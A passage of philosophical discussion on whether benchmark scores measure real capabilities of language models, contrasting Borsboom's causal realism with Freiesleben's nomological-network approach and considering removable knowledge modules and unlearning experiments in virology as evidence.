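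The weakest form of realism identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. This version of realism loses its causal content, because doing well on one set of questions doesn't cause a model to do well on another. Only a pattern of associations remains, close to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. Freiesleben prefers to start from such a network. A researcher would state in advance how reasoning should relate to memory, for instance, and then check whether benchmark scores follow the expected pattern.

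Borsboom objects that no correlation, however large, is enough to establish a cause. Freiesleben agrees, but replies that any real causal structure should produce some correlations. This reply is only partly reassuring for language models, because he proposes to calculate the correlations across all the models on a leaderboard. Like factor analysis, this would describe how models differ, and it could miss a dependence that every model shares.

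Removable modules support the realist's view better than facts about Paris do. A GRAM module is an identifiable part of the network, and changing its strength changes how well the model predicts texts across all of virology. That seems to meet both of Borsboom's conditions for at least one broad body of knowledge. But the researchers built the module in, so it is weak evidence that ordinary models contain anything similar. Knowledge of virology is also a simpler attribute than reasoning.

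Someone who sides with Freiesleben can still use removal experiments. If unlearning virology lowers medicine scores more than law scores, that is a relation between measurements, so it can go into a nomological network whether or not the model has a part that corresponds to virology. Calling the fall in medicine scores a *side effect* is harder, because it requires a boundary between virology and medicine, which the researcher has to draw if the model contains none.
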